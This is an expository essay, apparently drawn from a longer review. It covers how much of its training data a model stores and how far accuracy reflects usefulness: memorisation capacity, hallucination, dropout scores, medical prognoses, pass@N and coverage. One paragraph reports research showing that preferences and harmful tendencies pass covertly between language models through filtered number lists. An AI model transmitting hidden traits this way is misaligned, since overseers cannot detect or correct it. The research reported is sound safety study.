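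Freed and colleagues report that their method earned the highest average return on a set of control tasks with distracting backgrounds. On a set of robot-arm tasks in realistic rooms, it did about as well as a leading reconstruction-based method while using less than a third as many parameters. Distractors are harder to ignore when they resemble the task's own objects. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) reports that existing world models struggle to tell which of several similar moving objects matters, and addresses this by giving the model a description of the task.

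### What language models store

A language model's training loss covers every word in the record, whether or not anyone will need it. Predicting a random ten-digit number reduces log-loss by 33 bits, while knowing the answer to a yes-or-no medical question reduces it by at most one.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memorising. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. If it trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would have room for only 0.18 bits per token, far too little to store all its training data.

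Models trained on more real text memorised more, until they were full. Beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. When capacity is scarce, this shift lowers training loss. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to store and cuts the loss by 0.01 bits on each of ten million sentences saves 100 bits for every bit of storage, while a phone number that appears once saves only as many bits as it takes up. But what recurs is not always useful. Storing a cookie notice that appears on a million web pages saves even more per bit, though hardly anyone needs a model to recite it.

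A record also contains facts that no pattern can predict, written in a very regular style. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces false statements partly to this combination. Suppose 10,000 mentions of birthdays include 2,000 people who are each mentioned once. By a standard estimate, about 20% of further mentions will concern people who are not in the record. For such a person, a model gets the best expected log-loss by spreading the probability evenly over all 365 days, and a sentence generated from that forecast gives the wrong date 99.7% of the time. The model still produces confident falsehoods, even though it fits as well as any model could without knowing the date.

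Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving that response no credit. Suppose model A gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 55 right, 5 wrong and declines to answer the other 40. A ranks first on accuracy. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, B would lead by 50 to 20.

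It can also be hard to tell by looking whether information is surplus. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those lists, named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed between models, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

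A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the first model's parameters differ from the original's by a small change δ, which alters its outputs by Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to parameters. One small step training the second model to imitate the first changes the second model's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. Imitating the first model on any data therefore cannot move the second one away from it along δ, even if the data have nothing to do with owls. The numbers transmit the preference only to a model with the same initial parameters.

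### When accuracy requires memorising

Discarding everything that looks like surplus can also lower a model's value. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with a long tail, in which many rare kinds of example together make up a large share. A learner that sees just one example of a rare kind cannot tell whether it will help with future cases or is an oddity that will never recur.

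Suppose half of all data come from 5,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, and each kind has its own label, one of ten. In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 1,840 of these kinds appear exactly once. Together they will account for 18.4% of future data. A learner that memorises the single examples can label these cases correctly. One that ignores them has to guess and is wrong nine times out of ten, which adds 16.6 percentage points to its error rate. Memorising a rare but correctly labelled example only takes up space, provided that it doesn't affect predictions about anything else. The classifiers that Sanyal and colleagues studied didn't meet this condition, because the weights they used to fit wrong labels also changed their scores on other examples.

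Even the irrelevant parts of an example may be worth keeping. Brown and colleagues (2021) describe tasks in which every accurate learner has to store nearly everything about some of its examples (*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*). In one task, each example is a long string of digits, some of which are the same for all examples of its kind, while the rest are random.

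Suppose each string has 1,000 binary digits, of which 100 are fixed and the other 900 are random. After one example, any of the 1,000 might be fixed, so a learner that has to recognise the next example of that kind has good reason to keep them all. A second example will differ from the first in about half of the random digits, which leaves about 550 candidates. After five examples, about 156 remain. The 900 random digits are surplus from the start, but a learner can't identify them from one example.

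## Limits on how a learned correlation can be used

An accurate note about a coin earns a bettor nothing if the bettor can already see the coin, cannot bet on it, or lacks the key to read the note. Schools, job centres and hospitals face the same problems when they use predictions. They also face the problem that an accurate forecast of what will happen to someone can be a poor guide to whom to help.

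### Measuring value by deletion

Sudo measures the value of a memory as the agent's best payoff with it minus the agent's best payoff after deleting it and planning afresh. Without the memory, the agent still knows the rules, the odds and anything it can currently observe. Giving an agent more to see or do never lowers either payoff, but it can raise one more than the other. If the payoff without the memory rises more, the memory becomes worth less even when the agent is better off. Some changes raise only the payoff without the memory.

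Sudo does not account for the computation needed to use information, so a note that would take years to decipher counts as fully valuable. In practice, the note's value depends on the agent's resources.

### Results on a public board

Suppose the record lists three fair coins and the notebook holds two digits. When betting opens, the bookmaker posts the results of the first two coins on a public board but still takes bets on all three.

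| Note | Bits stored | Value with the board visible | Value with the board covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two coins | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Third coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the board visible, a bettor without notes already doubles the money twice, so notes on the first two coins add nothing. Covering the board makes fit and value agree again.

Sudo's device restores it differently, by letting the agent act on more. Its board is a physical copy of two bits, and at first the agent can read the copy but not draw work from it. Once the agent can also draw work from the copy, it needs to know the copy's state, which only the memory records. The larger note is then worth two units of work, and the smaller one is worth one.

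An imperfect board can also reverse the ranking. If each posted result is right 90% of the time, a note on either posted coin adds 0.469 doublings to what the board provides, and notes on both add 0.938. That is still less than the 1 doubling from the third coin. The ranking changes back when the board's accuracy drops below about 89%.

### Knowledge without a lever

In Sudo's example, a device faces one of two equally likely tasks, each of which lets it draw work from a different bit. Its memory starts with a copy of the first task's bit, which is worth half a unit of work on average. The memory then gains information by copying n other bits from its surroundings, but its value stays at half a unit.

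The extra bits add no value because they carry no information about the two bits the device can use, and neither task lets the device act on the extra bits themselves. If a third task let it do so, and all three tasks were equally likely, the memory would be worth 3.67 units after ten copies.

A prediction may not help someone decide what to do, even when the outcome matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance of frost tonight, which would destroy $8,000 worth of a farmer's fruit unless the farmer covers the trees. The table shows how much a perfect forecast is worth at different costs of covering them.

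| Cost of covering | Expected cost without a forecast | Expected cost with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No covers available | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $400 | $50 | $350 |
| $400 | $400 | $20 | $380 |
| $100 | $100 | $5 | $95 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every row. It is worth most when covers cost $400, the price at which a farmer without a forecast would be undecided about using them. When covers cost $100, a farmer without a forecast would use them every night, so the forecast saves only the cost of using them on nights without frost.

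*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes the same point about schools. Predicting a student's results does not improve them unless someone then acts, for instance by providing tutoring or financial support.

### A note that needs a key

A note can also be valuable while appearing to contain no information about the record. Suppose the record lists two fair coins, and the notebook already holds a copy of a random digit, called the pad. The pad has nothing to do with the coins, and the bookmaker will display it when betting opens. The bettor can replace the copy with one of two notes:

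- Whether both coins landed tails.
- The first coin's result, written as 0 or 1, if the pad is 0, or the opposite digit if the pad is 1.

The first note still has a fit of 0.811 bits and a value of 0.811 doublings. The coded note is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however the coin landed, so it shares no information with the record. But a bettor who can see the pad can decode the note and gain a full doubling. For that bettor, ranking the notes by the information they share with the record puts the less valuable one first. The ranking is correct for a bettor who cannot see the pad, because the coded note is worthless without it.

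This reversal requires the memory to contain information about the pad from a source other than the record. Sudo rules out the reversal for a learner that starts with a blank memory and a record unrelated to the pad.

Fit adjusted for side information gives the right order in both the coded-note and public-board examples. It does not show whether the bettor can act on the information, because a note about a coin that the bettor can neither see nor bet on still raises the adjusted fit by a full bit.

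### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which middle-school students would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the system's scores for about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known.

The scores sorted students well. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen graduate had an 80% chance of having a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate. Guessing would give 50%.

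The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, by different amounts for different groups. Among students with a true graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students scored closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of non-White students with the same risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the system's cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike but had different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would suggest that the label had an effect. Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. An effect of that size would be substantial, about the difference between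 schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and they provide little evidence about students far from the cutoff.

Randomised evidence on such systems is also weak. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools that found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also found a reduction in course failure.

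One possible explanation is that schools had no clear way to act on the scores. The department advised them to attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to do so. Nobody systematically recorded how schools responded, so it is hard to tell whether the help was ineffective or students never received it.

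The individual scores may also have been largely redundant, since the state could tell which schools were struggling without them. Within a school, students' test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to whether they graduated, while differences between schools were large. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by information about their schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores.

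The argument assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. Help would then do as much for a student with a 60% chance of graduating as for one with an 80% chance, so there is no benefit in telling them apart. If help worked only for students on the verge of leaving, individual scores would matter more. The comparison also uses past data rather than a trial of the alternative. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

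### Better predictions or more places

A more accurate score may also add little because an agency can help only a few people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares better prediction with greater capacity, using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Its model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and explained 15% of the variation (R² = 0.15), which is typical of predictions about people's lives.

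Value here means the share of the worst-off jobseekers whom the employment office selects for screening. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted over a year, the German threshold for long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of these cases, and screening 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, the office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers.

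The prediction-access ratio is the gain from a given increase in capacity divided by the gain from a given improvement in prediction. Suppose an office wants to find the worst-off 15% of jobseekers, can screen 15% of them, and has a predictor with an R² of 0.15. The comparison of alternatives below assumes that outcomes and errors are normally distributed, as in the paper's theoretical model.

| Option | R² | Share screened | Share of the worst-off found |
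|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.15 | 15% | 32% |
| Better prediction | 0.25 | 15% | 38% |
| More capacity | 0.15 | 25% | 47% |

The ratio is about 2.3, so adding capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than 2.3 times as much as improving the model. The comparison needs these costs because there is no natural way to equate 0.1 of R² with screening another 10% of jobseekers.

Better prediction has the advantage in two situations. When R² is near zero, the office selects people almost at random, so even a crude model helps a lot. When predictions are nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need, each remaining error gives a place to the wrong person. Most real systems operate between these extremes. In the German data, replacing the full model with a decision tree that fits on one page reduced the share of high-risk jobseekers found by only 1–8%.

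Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider how the office finds people to help, but they do not measure whether its support shortened anyone's unemployment. They also assume that screening someone by mistake does no harm. An earlier paper, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), considers the benefit of the intervention. If most people gain something from help, helping two of them is better than working out which one would gain more.

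### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of acting

Covering fruit trees does not change the weather, so a farmer only needs to know whether frost is coming. A doctor's treatment, by contrast, changes the outcome that a survival model predicts. Choosing whom to treat requires a comparison of two outcomes for each kind of patient:

effect of treatment = expected outcome with treatment − expected outcome without it.

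A model trained on past patients predicts outcomes under the treatment those patients received. If doctors treated everyone, even a perfect record of millions of patients contains no direct evidence about what happens without treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital decides to keep treating the patients with the best predicted survival. A model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

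The following figures are made up, for 100 patients of each kind.

| Tumour growth | Alive after six months with radiotherapy | Alive without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Fast | 50 | 20 | 30 |

A hospital gave radiotherapy to all 200 patients in its records. A model trained on those records predicts a 70% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% for the others, which exactly matches the recorded survival rates. The hospital then cuts the number of treatments to 100.

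| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors out of 200 | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 0.60 |
| Patients with slow-growing tumours | 90 | 0.75 |
| 100 patients at random | 104 | 0.67 |
| Patients with fast-growing tumours | 118 | 0.59 |

Using the model to allocate 100 treatments leads to 14 more deaths than drawing lots. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because withholding treatment from the patients with the worse forecast lowers their survival further. Of the three allocation methods, treating the patients with fast-growing tumours saves the most lives but gives the lowest AUC.

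By the deletion measure, knowing how fast a tumour grows is still worth 14 lives here. Someone who knew the effects of treatment would use the growth rate to pick out the fast-growing tumours for treatment, and would save 118 patients instead of 104. The harm comes from using a forecast of survival as if it were a forecast of benefit from treatment.

A forecast of risk is enough to rank patients for treatment when those at highest risk also benefit the most. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one.

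### What accuracy after deployment can show

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the rise in AUC is not peculiar to this example. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, and now treat only the group with the better forecast. If the treatment helps both groups, the model's AUC cannot fall, even though the untreated group is worse off. The reverse can also happen. If doctors begin to treat high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, AUC falls because some of the people whom the model expected to die survive. A hospital that monitored only AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

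Checking calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive without treatment. A second theorem shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. This means that doctors either made the same decisions as before or changed them only where treatment had no effect.

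van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment. That is true only of the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy did nothing for some patients, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to them would spare them the side effects and remain calibrated.

These results come from theorems, a hypothetical case and simulations, without patient data. The theorems cover only cases with two groups of patients where past practice was to treat everyone or no one. The results show that a model can be accurate after deployment and still cause harm, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

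Using a model can also stop a hospital from discovering that the model is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology later improved, some of the excluded patients might benefit, but the hospital's new records would not show this because none of them would receive the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such predictions hinder learning even when they do not change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the forecast for the wrong reason.

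Estimating the effect of treatment avoids these mistakes, but it needs better data. The most direct source is an experiment that assigns treatment at random. If half of a group receives treatment, the estimated effect has about twice the standard error of the group's average outcome, so estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many patients. Without random assignment, doctors may have treated the patients who were already more likely to recover, and an analyst has to correct for every such difference between treated and untreated patients.

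Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the use of a model by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. This comes close to the deletion measure, except that caregivers without the model will probably carry on as usual instead of finding the best alternative. A trial in Wisconsin could have shown that the scores improved on existing practice without showing that they improved on targeting by school.

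### Training on the cost of decisions

Another response is decision-focused learning, which trains a model for the quality of the decisions it leads to instead of the accuracy of its predictions. A model's decision loss is the payoff of the best action minus the payoff of the action that looks best under the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues place work by Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) in a large literature on learning how to allocate resources from data.

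Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and two models predict the travel times in minutes.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Sum of squared errors | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 30 | 32 | | |
| Model A | 33 | 31 | 10 | 2 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 1,184 | 0 |

Model A is far more accurate, but a driver who follows its predictions takes the slower road. Training favours model A under squared error and model B under decision loss. As with classifiers, the choice of loss matters most when no available model can predict everything well.

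Like a classifier's error rate, decision loss is difficult to minimise directly, so engineers use a smoother surrogate. When road 1 is faster by d minutes and the model predicts that it is faster by m minutes, one surrogate is

max(0, d − 2m).

The surrogate loss is never lower than the decision loss, and it falls steadily as the prediction moves in the right direction. Here d is 2, so model A, with m = −2, has a surrogate loss of 6, and model B, with m = 10, has a surrogate loss of 0. With thousands of possible routes, calculating the surrogate loss means solving a route-planning problem for each training example, which can make training much slower.

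The training also depends on knowing the decision in advance. Model B learned which of the two original roads was faster, but not how long either would take. Suppose a third road opens that takes 40 minutes, and both models predict its time correctly. A driver using model B takes the new road, because the model predicts 50 and 60 minutes for the other two. That driver loses 10 minutes, while a driver using model A loses 2.

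Calculating decision loss still requires knowing what would have happened under a different action. A traffic service can record the times on both roads, whichever one the driver takes. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital has only seen treated patients, so it cannot calculate the loss from treating the wrong ones.

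## Resource budgets

A short note can be worth more than a long one when resources are limited and less when they are plentiful, even though the budget doesn't change how well either note fits the record. Budgets can limit energy, money, attempts at a task, the computation for using what a model has stored, or the remaining training steps.

### A key and a larger note

Sudo compares two ways of filling an 80-bit memory. The first copies 80 random bits that describe a medium from which a device can draw work. The second copies a 20-bit key to a lock that guards 100 kT of energy. The device later encounters either the medium or the lock, with equal probability.

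| Note | Fit (bits) | Average value with nothing to spend | Average value with a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medium | 80 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| The key | 20 | at least 50 − C | at most 13.9 + C |

Each known bit of the medium yields 0.69 units at any budget. The key's value depends on what a device could do without it. With no energy budget and only three steps, a device without the key has about three chances in a million of opening the lock, so the key is worth nearly the whole prize. A device with enough energy can reset the register that holds the key, which takes at least 0.69 units per bit, or 13.9 for all 20 bits. It can then collect the prize without having been given the key, so having the key saves little more than the energy needed for the reset.

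C is a bookkeeping constant that Sudo assumes to be finite but does not calculate. With these numbers, the order is guaranteed to reverse only if C is below 13.9, which nobody has proved. For any finite C, a large enough medium and prize would produce the same reversal. The proof covers only a budget of zero and budgets of at least 13.9 + C. Between them, the order could in principle change more than once.

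The reversal also depends on which notes are available. A note with the key and 60 bits about the medium would fill as much of the memory as the 80-bit copy, and fit would rank the two equally. By Sudo's bounds, the first note would be worth at least as much as the copy when the budget is large, and far more when there is no budget and C is small.

### One attempt or many

People who use language models often have a budget of attempts. They can ask for several answers to a programming problem, run each against tests, and keep one that passes. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct.

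Suppose two prompts each have one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.11, and model B gives each with a probability of 0.3. A has the lower mean log-loss, 1.16 nats against 1.20.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.647 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.972 |
| 30 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

A is better with one or two attempts and B with three or more, though the difference becomes negligible with enough attempts. Extra attempts barely help A on its easy prompt, and it needs many to solve its hard one.

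Log-loss is a mixture of these results. If s is the probability of a correct answer, then

−ln s = (1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + …

The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − s)^N, and the log-loss is the sum of these failure rates over every N, each divided by N. A has the lower total because its lower failure rates at one and two attempts outweigh its higher rates at all the others. Someone who knows how many attempts they will get cares only about the term for that number.

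Pass@N assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. If an imperfect reward model selects the answer instead, more attempts also give it more chances to select a bad one that it scores too highly. This is one reason developers limit the KL divergence from the original model.

### Confidence and repeated attempts

Extra attempts help only if they differ. Suppose that for some kind of problem, answer X is correct 70% of the time and answer Y the other 30%, and nothing in the prompt shows which is correct in a given case.

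| Probability of X | Probability of Y | Expected log-loss (nats) | Success with one attempt | Success with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The confident model does best of the three with one attempt but by far the worst with ten, because it keeps repeating X. Expected log-loss is lowest for the model that matches the true frequencies. But a model trained repeatedly on the same problems can lower its training loss by moving each recorded answer's probability towards 1. If this confidence carries over to new problems, the model becomes like the one in the top row.

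*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports this pattern in a model fine-tuned on MATH, a collection of competition problems. With many attempts per problem, the model's success on test problems fell as training continued. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the whole answer produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. The model was often highly confident, but only some of its high-confidence answers were correct. They saw a similar trend on problems from AIME, a harder competition. They propose limiting the model's confidence during training.

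### What coverage measures

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure of fit that takes the number of attempts into account. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the source of the data gives response y to prompt x, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability. Then

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N, for a prompt and response drawn from the source.

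Cov_N is the share of the source's responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability the source does, so a low Cov_N means good coverage. If the source always gives the correct answer in the two-prompt example, the source's probability divided by the model's is 1.1 on one prompt and 9.1 on the other for model A, and 3.3 on both for model B. At N = 5, Cov_N is therefore 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

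Suppose the source always answers correctly and the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 1/M. The chance that N attempts all fail is then at most (1 − 1/M)^N, which is less than e^(−N/M). With M = 10, 46 attempts reduce it to 1%. The general result allows for several good responses and needs about twice as many attempts. If Cov_10 is 2%, the success rate of the best of 93 attempts is at most three percentage points below the source's.

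Poor coverage can also make success impossible within the budget. Suppose a task counts as correct only the responses to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the source's probability. The model's chance of producing one of these in N attempts is at most N times its chance in one attempt, and so at most half the source's chance in one attempt. The model therefore falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. Good coverage is thus necessary for the model to succeed on every possible task, but the missing responses may not matter on a particular one. For example, a model that reaches the right answers in different words from the source can have poor coverage and still do well.

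The source must also be good at the task. If it answers correctly only 10% of the time, the responses missing from the model could all be correct. A coverage failure of 1% could then lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

### From KL divergence to coverage

A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage. Write r for the ratio p/q. The KL divergence is the average of ln r over responses from the source, and the average of 1/r is at most 1. The average of ln r − 1 + 1/r is therefore at most the KL divergence. This quantity is never negative, and it is greater than ln N − 1 whenever r is at least N. It follows that

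Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N greater than e.

With a KL divergence of 1 nat, this bound guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10% only when N is at least about 60,000. The required N grows exponentially with the divergence, and the divergence of a whole response grows with its length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and the required N exceeds 10^43.

This bound is nearly exact for some pairs of source and model but far too loose for others, because the KL divergence is an average that a few responses can dominate. Suppose that 1% of prompts require 1,000 yes-or-no choices that the model can only guess, and that it handles the rest perfectly. The guesses add 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, but Cov_N is never above 1% for N greater than 1. Doubling the number of choices doubles the divergence but doesn't change this 1% limit.

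The model that rules out tails after ten heads in a row is another example. Its KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is 10% for every N above 1 because tails comes up only 10% of the time. If tails were common, the sample would almost certainly have included it.

### Why likelihood training can give good coverage

Maximum likelihood rarely selects a model with poor coverage, because every response that the model gives far too little probability lowers its likelihood sharply. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. For any candidate q, the chance that its likelihood on n examples matches or exceeds that of the true source p is at most

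(average of √(q/p))^n,

where the average is over responses from the source. If Cov_10 for the candidate is c, this average is at most 1 − 0.23c, so the chance is at most e^(−0.23cn). Take a list of 1,000 candidates that includes the true source, and a record of 10,000 examples. Adding up the chances over the list shows that, with 95% probability, the candidate with the highest likelihood has a Cov_10 below 0.5%. The length of the responses does not enter the calculation.

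Chen and colleagues prove a sharper version for classes with infinitely many models. Their bound has two parts. The first depends on the number of models when even slightly different ones are counted separately, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. The second accounts for rare responses that may be missing from the record, and it depends on a much coarser count of the models. Neither part depends explicitly on response length. In this sense, coverage can improve faster than log-loss as the record grows.

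The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that one of the candidate models is exactly the source of the data. Without this assumption, maximum likelihood can choose the model with worse coverage no matter how much data there is. Suppose the source gives two answers equally often to every prompt, and there are two candidates.

| Candidate | Common prompts (96%) | Rare prompts (4%) | KL divergence (nats) | Cov_10 |
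|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.065 | 2% |

With enough data, maximum likelihood selects the second candidate, which almost never gives one of the answers to the rare prompts. The first candidate would produce either answer to any prompt within ten attempts at least 97% of the time. This limitation matters because a real language model cannot match the source of its training text exactly. Chen and colleagues prove better guarantees for convex classes of models and leave a fuller study of mismatched classes to future work.

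The theorem also concerns the maximum-likelihood candidate, not the training steps that lead to it. In a simplified model with fixed features, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary single-pass gradient descent can have worse coverage on longer responses. Some prompts produce very large updates, which force a low learning rate, so other prompts take too long to learn. Normalising the size of the updates removes the dependence on length.

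### Choosing a checkpoint

To test whether coverage and log-loss diverge in practice, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph has eight middle layers of four nodes, and some of the nodes are dead ends. Two layers offer a choice between an odd and an even node, so each graph has four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the source chooses a node by one parity rule, and in the other 10% it follows the opposite rule. The parity of half the nodes in the graph determines which rule applies, and this calculation is too hard for the model to learn in fine-tuning.

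Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on a mixture in which both rules were equally common. During fine-tuning, its KL divergence fell steadily, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model came to favour the more common rule. KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N.

In a simplified version with two paths, a model that cannot tell the graphs apart could give the two rules either equal probabilities or probabilities that match their frequencies.

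| Probabilities of the two rules | Expected log-loss (nats) | Success with one attempt | Success with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.965 |

Further training, shown in the second row, halves the log-loss and raises the chance of success on the first attempt, but lowers the chance of success within ten attempts.

Chen and colleagues designed this task to produce the conflict, so it does not show how common the conflict is in large language models. In a second experiment, which supports the claim about length, they trained on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 middle layers, in which a small share of the paths was too hard to learn. At the end of training, KL divergence had grown in proportion to path length, while coverage was about the same at all three lengths.

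In the experiments, the researchers knew the source's probabilities. A developer usually does not, so cannot calculate coverage directly. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead:

1. For each pair of checkpoints, count the responses in the data to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability.
2. Record each checkpoint's highest count against any rival.
3. Choose the checkpoint for which this highest count is lowest.

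In the two-path example with N = 4, the even model gives the rarer path five times the probability that the skewed model does, which counts against the skewed model on 10% of the data. The skewed model never gives a path more than 1.8 times the even model's probability, so the even model wins the tournament despite its higher log-loss.

The tournament does not require realisability, but its guarantee is loose. With N = 100 and ignoring constant factors, the winner's failure rate at a ratio of 1,000 is at most the best checkpoint's failure rate at a ratio of 10, plus 10 percentage points and a term that shrinks with more data. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked better checkpoints for repeated attempts than KL divergence did. It is more useful when the target tasks are still unknown, because a developer who already has the problems and a way to check answers can measure pass@N directly.

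### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model's correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this extends the range of problems a model can solve or only raises its success on the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given many.

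These made-up figures show how both can happen. Before training, a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.001. Average success on the first attempt rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but success with 256 attempts falls from 0.997 to 0.61. Training had little opportunity to improve the model on the harder problem, because with 16 samples per problem, at least one correct answer to it would have appeared only 28% of the time.

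Pass@N can overstate a model's ability, because a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also sound would exclude most such guesses. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between covering whole responses and covering only final answers, which can be easier and is enough if only the answer matters.

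Longer training may also give different results. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the original model failed at every attempt. This could happen even if training only strengthens skills the model already has. For example, if a problem takes four steps and the original model has a 5% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance to 80% per step, the model solves the hard problem 41% of the time.

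The original model could already produce that solution in principle, since language models normally give every possible response some probability. But with 256 attempts, it would have found the solution less than 0.2% of the time. Whether training has extended what the model can solve therefore depends on how many attempts count as feasible. Chen and colleagues take Yue and colleagues' findings as evidence that reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model has poor coverage, but they say the minimum conditions for it to succeed are unclear.

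### Information that a limited user can extract

A limited computation budget can make two notes differ in value even when they are equally informative about a bet. Suppose a record lists the results of two fair coin flips, and the bookmaker takes bets on whether they differ. One note gives both results, and the other gives only whether they differ. The first has a fit of 2 bits and the second 1 bit, but either lets a bettor who can compare two results double their money. A bettor who can only weigh each result separately gains nothing from the first note, despite its better fit, because neither result alone changes the odds that the two differ.

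Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what such a user can extract. They start with a set of allowed predictors and compare

usable information = lowest expected log-loss without the note − lowest expected log-loss with it.

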